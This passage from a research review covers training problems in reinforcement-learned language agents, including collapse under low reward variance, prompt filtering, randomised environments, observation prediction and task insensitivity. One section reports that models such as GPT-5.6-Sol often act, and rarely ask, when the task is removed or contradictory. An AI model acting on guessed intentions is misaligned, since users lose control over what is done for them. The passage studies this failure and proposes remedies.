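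During ordinary training, this score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, a continuous version of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

Mutual information is therefore the better warning sign, though 0.39 is a modest correlation with large exceptions. In one set of Sokoban runs, the most successful agent solved 45% of puzzles with a retrieval score of 36%, while an agent with a retrieval score of 91% solved only 16%. The test also examines only the reasoning, so an agent could score well by copying the puzzle's layout into its reasoning and still choose moves that don't depend on the layout.

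### How similar rewards could cause the collapse

Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with the advantage, which compares an attempt's reward with the average for the same prompt. If a puzzle is so easy or so hard that every attempt earns about the same, all the advantages are close to zero, and the model learns almost nothing from the reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the reward-driven part of the update can be no larger than

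C × √Var(R | x),

where Var(R | x) is the variance in reward among attempts at prompt x, and C depends on how strongly the model's parameters affect its output.

The training objective also includes a KL penalty and an entropy bonus that encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. Neither term depends on reward, so both keep changing the model when the advantages vanish. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the reward-driven part of the update grew with the variance, while the part from the other two terms stayed about the same. Those two terms therefore have more influence on prompts where all attempts earn similar rewards. Wang and colleagues argue that, because these terms apply equally to every prompt, they push the reasoning towards text that fits any prompt.

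GRPO can make this worse by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose no attempt solves a Sokoban puzzle, but half use eight moves and half use ten. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so the rewards differ by only 0.2. GRPO still assigns advantages of +1 and −1, as if half the attempts had solved the puzzle.

To test the role of reward variance, the researchers trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every batch. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of puzzles, and the one trained on the lowest-variance quarter solved 11.0%. Estimated mutual information fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

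This supports the claim that low reward variance weakens dependence on the input. The evidence that the other two terms are responsible is weaker. If they erase that dependence, reducing their strength should restore it, but when Wang and colleagues varied their strength, entropy changed more than the estimate of mutual information did. The KL penalty is especially unlikely to be the cause, because it pulls the model towards its original version, which does use its prompts. Wang and colleagues prove in their appendix that a model that stays close enough to the original keeps nearly the same mutual information.

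### Training on the prompts where rewards differ

The proposed remedy is to skip prompts from which the model learns little. For each batch, the algorithm ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the fewest top-ranked prompts that together account for, say, 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, it trains on the first two and drops the rest.

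The table gives the highest success rate during training, first without this filter and then with it. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. MetaMathQA is a set of maths problems, and Countdown is a game in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
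| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |

Filtering raised average performance across tasks for every algorithm and model that Wang and colleagues tried. It also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because the model had fewer attempts to learn from. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because for the same model on Sokoban it ranges from about 3 to 20 percentage points in different parts of the paper.

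Success can also rise without the agent becoming more dependent on its input. In another experiment, the researchers kept every prompt but trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts at each one. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

Filtering works best when some prompts have much higher reward variance than others. On FrozenLake with GRPO, the prompts had similar variances, so the filter mostly discarded useful data, which probably explains the lower score.

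### Randomness as a cost to learning

Atari researchers add randomness so that an agent can't succeed by replaying a sequence, but Wang and colleagues treat randomness in the environment as noise that weakens learning. They varied the randomness of movement in FrozenLake from 0% to 100%. As randomness increased, success fell with and without the filter. The estimate of mutual information also fell, and reasoning about the same input became more varied. The filter gave a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but it disappeared between 80% and 100%.

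The filter fails there because it can't tell skill from luck. The variance in reward is the sum of two parts:

Var(R | x) = variance from the agent's choices + variance from luck.

By Wang and colleagues' argument, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update based on G attempts is at most

√(G × variance from choices / variance from luck).

With 16 attempts, if luck contributes 16 times as much variance as the agent's choices, the ratio can't exceed 1. (The paper's version uses the total variance in place of the variance from choices. Since the total includes luck, that bound can never fall below √G, however noisy the game.)

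The FrozenLake experiment doesn't refute the Atari advice, because randomness can make learning harder and still be necessary to rule out replay. The experiment measures how well an agent learns a random game, not whether an agent that learned a deterministic game would cope with a disturbance. Success also falls partly because no choice helps much when movement is almost entirely random, so even a perfect agent would fail often and gain little from its observations.

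GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so using a new map for each prompt adds no randomness to the comparison as long as every attempt at that prompt uses the same map. Random slipping does add randomness, because two attempts with identical choices can end differently. Developers may therefore be able to discourage memorisation without adding much randomness to the comparison by varying the tasks widely and using random outcomes sparingly, though Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches.

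### Randomised environments for language agents

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, randomised the agent's observations without changing the rules or rewards. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time and tested it in others. In about half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a remark that the wall is blue. They reasoned that an agent has to learn to pick out relevant details when they are mixed with distracting ones.

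The extra text improved success in 11 of 15 comparisons. A model trained with it on WebShop, a simulated online shop, solved 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% when trained without it. But in 14 of the 15 comparisons, the model still did worse than it had before the training, so the text mostly reduced the damage from specialising. Too much extra text made the training task itself hard to learn.

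Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied domain randomization, a method from robotics, to agents that call software tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with 16 kinds of alteration, including typing errors in the user's request, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it on 199 single-turn tasks, with these alterations and with others not used in training. In the tests with new alterations, the model's first tool call returned an error, such as a timeout, and the model had to recover on its next turn.

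| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Unaltered tasks | First tool call fails |
|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Training on unaltered tasks made the model slightly better when everything worked and worse when a tool failed. Training on altered tasks avoided that loss, although no tool ever failed during training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. The model gave up without another call in about 240 cases, down from 380. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so its further attempts were not always sensible.

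*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) extends the idea to models that locate buttons and other screen elements. It likens training on fixed screenshots to training a robot in a simulator with only one visual style. It adds variety by editing the code of saved web pages and rendering them again.

### Learning to predict what an action will do

Another approach is to train the agent to predict its next observation. Reward measures only how well an attempt went, whereas each observation shows what a particular action did. The agent collects these observations anyway, so the extra training needs no new data.

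Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, alternate the two kinds of training. After every few reinforcement-learning updates, the model also trains to minimise

−log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

averaged over the steps it has just taken. This quantity is large when the model gave a low probability to the observation that actually followed. With GRPO, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success from 66.1% to 73.7% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 83.6% on ALFWorld. The gains were smaller with GiGPO, which already performed better.

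Practising prediction seems to help throughout training, not just at the start. A smaller model succeeded on 56.8% of WebShop tasks without it, 61.8% when it practised only during the first 40 steps, and 66.2% when it continued to the end. Ordinary GRPO didn't preserve the model's ability to predict the next page. The extra training slightly lowered the smaller model's score on a school mathematics test, from 57.9% to 56.5%.

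*Don't Mask the Environment* adds prediction earlier, when the agent is fine-tuned on recorded runs. Developers usually train the agent to reproduce only the actions in those runs and use the observations as context. This left the model worse at predicting terminal output than before fine-tuning. The paper's alternative, ActObs, trains the agent to predict both actions and observations. The table compares the two methods after the same reinforcement learning.

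| Model and test | Actions only | Actions and observations |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, Terminal-Bench, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 8B, Terminal-Bench, one attempt | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 8B, Terminal-Bench, best of 16 attempts | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| 4B, code editing, one attempt | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| 8B, code editing, one attempt | 12.7% | 14.2% |

The larger model became less likely to solve a Terminal-Bench task in a single attempt, but it solved more tasks when given many attempts. Continuing to predict observations during reinforcement learning, as TAPO does, had mixed results in these experiments. It lowered single-attempt success on Terminal-Bench from 12.3% to 9.6% for the larger model fine-tuned only on actions.

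Even when predicting observations makes an agent more successful, it doesn't prove that the agent relies on them more. In a fully deterministic game with a fixed routine, a model could predict every observation from the step number alone, much as a network could estimate the value of a StarCraft battle with every feature hidden. A more direct test would be to edit the observations and check whether the agent's actions change.

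### Following the situation and neglecting the task

A language agent can also read its observations closely but neglect its instructions. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from recorded episodes and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the history, the current observation and the available actions, and told the model it could ask a question instead of acting.

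GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 94.6% in WebShop and 36.7% in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when the context suggested a next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but only 28.9% of the time when the context left the choice open. The model was therefore using its observations, unlike the Bowling network, but it had no reason to think the user wanted the suggested step.

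Opening a safe is harmless, but some other actions were harder to justify. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 of those cases its output described the task as missing or unclear. Another language model, used as a judge, rated all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details.

In a further test, the researchers made the task incomplete or contradictory and let the agents play whole episodes. In 82.2% of episodes, the agent never asked for the missing information. Asking was often unnecessary, since an instruction like "kettle shelf" is enough to suggest putting a kettle on a shelf. In ScienceWorld, though, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It failed 62 episodes that it had completed when given the full task, and it asked no questions in 59 of them.

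These tests used finished models, so they don't show that training caused the neglect. To study training, Liu, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned seven smaller models on recorded runs and measured attention, the weight a network gives each earlier token when generating the next one. Attention to the task description generally fell during training, while attention to the current observation rose. This is suggestive but indirect evidence that training causes the neglect, because later tokens can carry information about the task even if the model no longer attends to the original words.

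The researchers therefore also changed the task and checked whether the model still took the action recorded for the original task, which no longer fit. Qwen3-8B did so in 0.6% of its ALFWorld responses before fine-tuning and 14.3% afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 2.6% to 42.9%. Reinforcement learning also raised the rate for Qwen3-4B in WebShop, from 10.0% to 34.8%. Part of these increases may reflect growing competence, since before training, a model may seldom choose the recorded action even for the original task.

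Training on examples that restated the task before every action didn't solve the problem. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put one in a drawer. The retrieval test in *RAGEN-2* could have missed this failure, because the model's reasoning would have been easy to match to its prompt.

Liu, Lin and colleagues propose a penalty based on pairs of tasks. For each training example, they keep the context and the recorded response but swap the task for a similar one. They then compute

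ρ = prediction loss under the swapped task / prediction loss under the original task.

If the model relies on the task, the recorded response should be harder to predict after the swap, which makes ρ larger. The method adds

0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

to the usual training loss, where ρ₀ is the ratio before fine-tuning. The penalty therefore applies only when the model has become less sensitive to the swap than it was at the start.

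The penalty raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The model took unsuitable recorded actions less often and paid more attention to the task. The swapped task had to resemble the original; randomly chosen tasks brought almost no benefit. This may be because a response about phones is already very unlikely after a request to clean a bowl, so the comparison teaches the model little.

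For reinforcement learning, the researchers copy some of the below-average attempts, pair the copies with a similar but different task, and train the model to make those responses less likely under that task too. With this method, Qwen3-4B's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 46.7% to 59.4%, with gains of about 4 points in the other two environments. The rate of unsuitable recorded actions in WebShop fell from 34.8% to 28.4%, still almost three times the rate before training.
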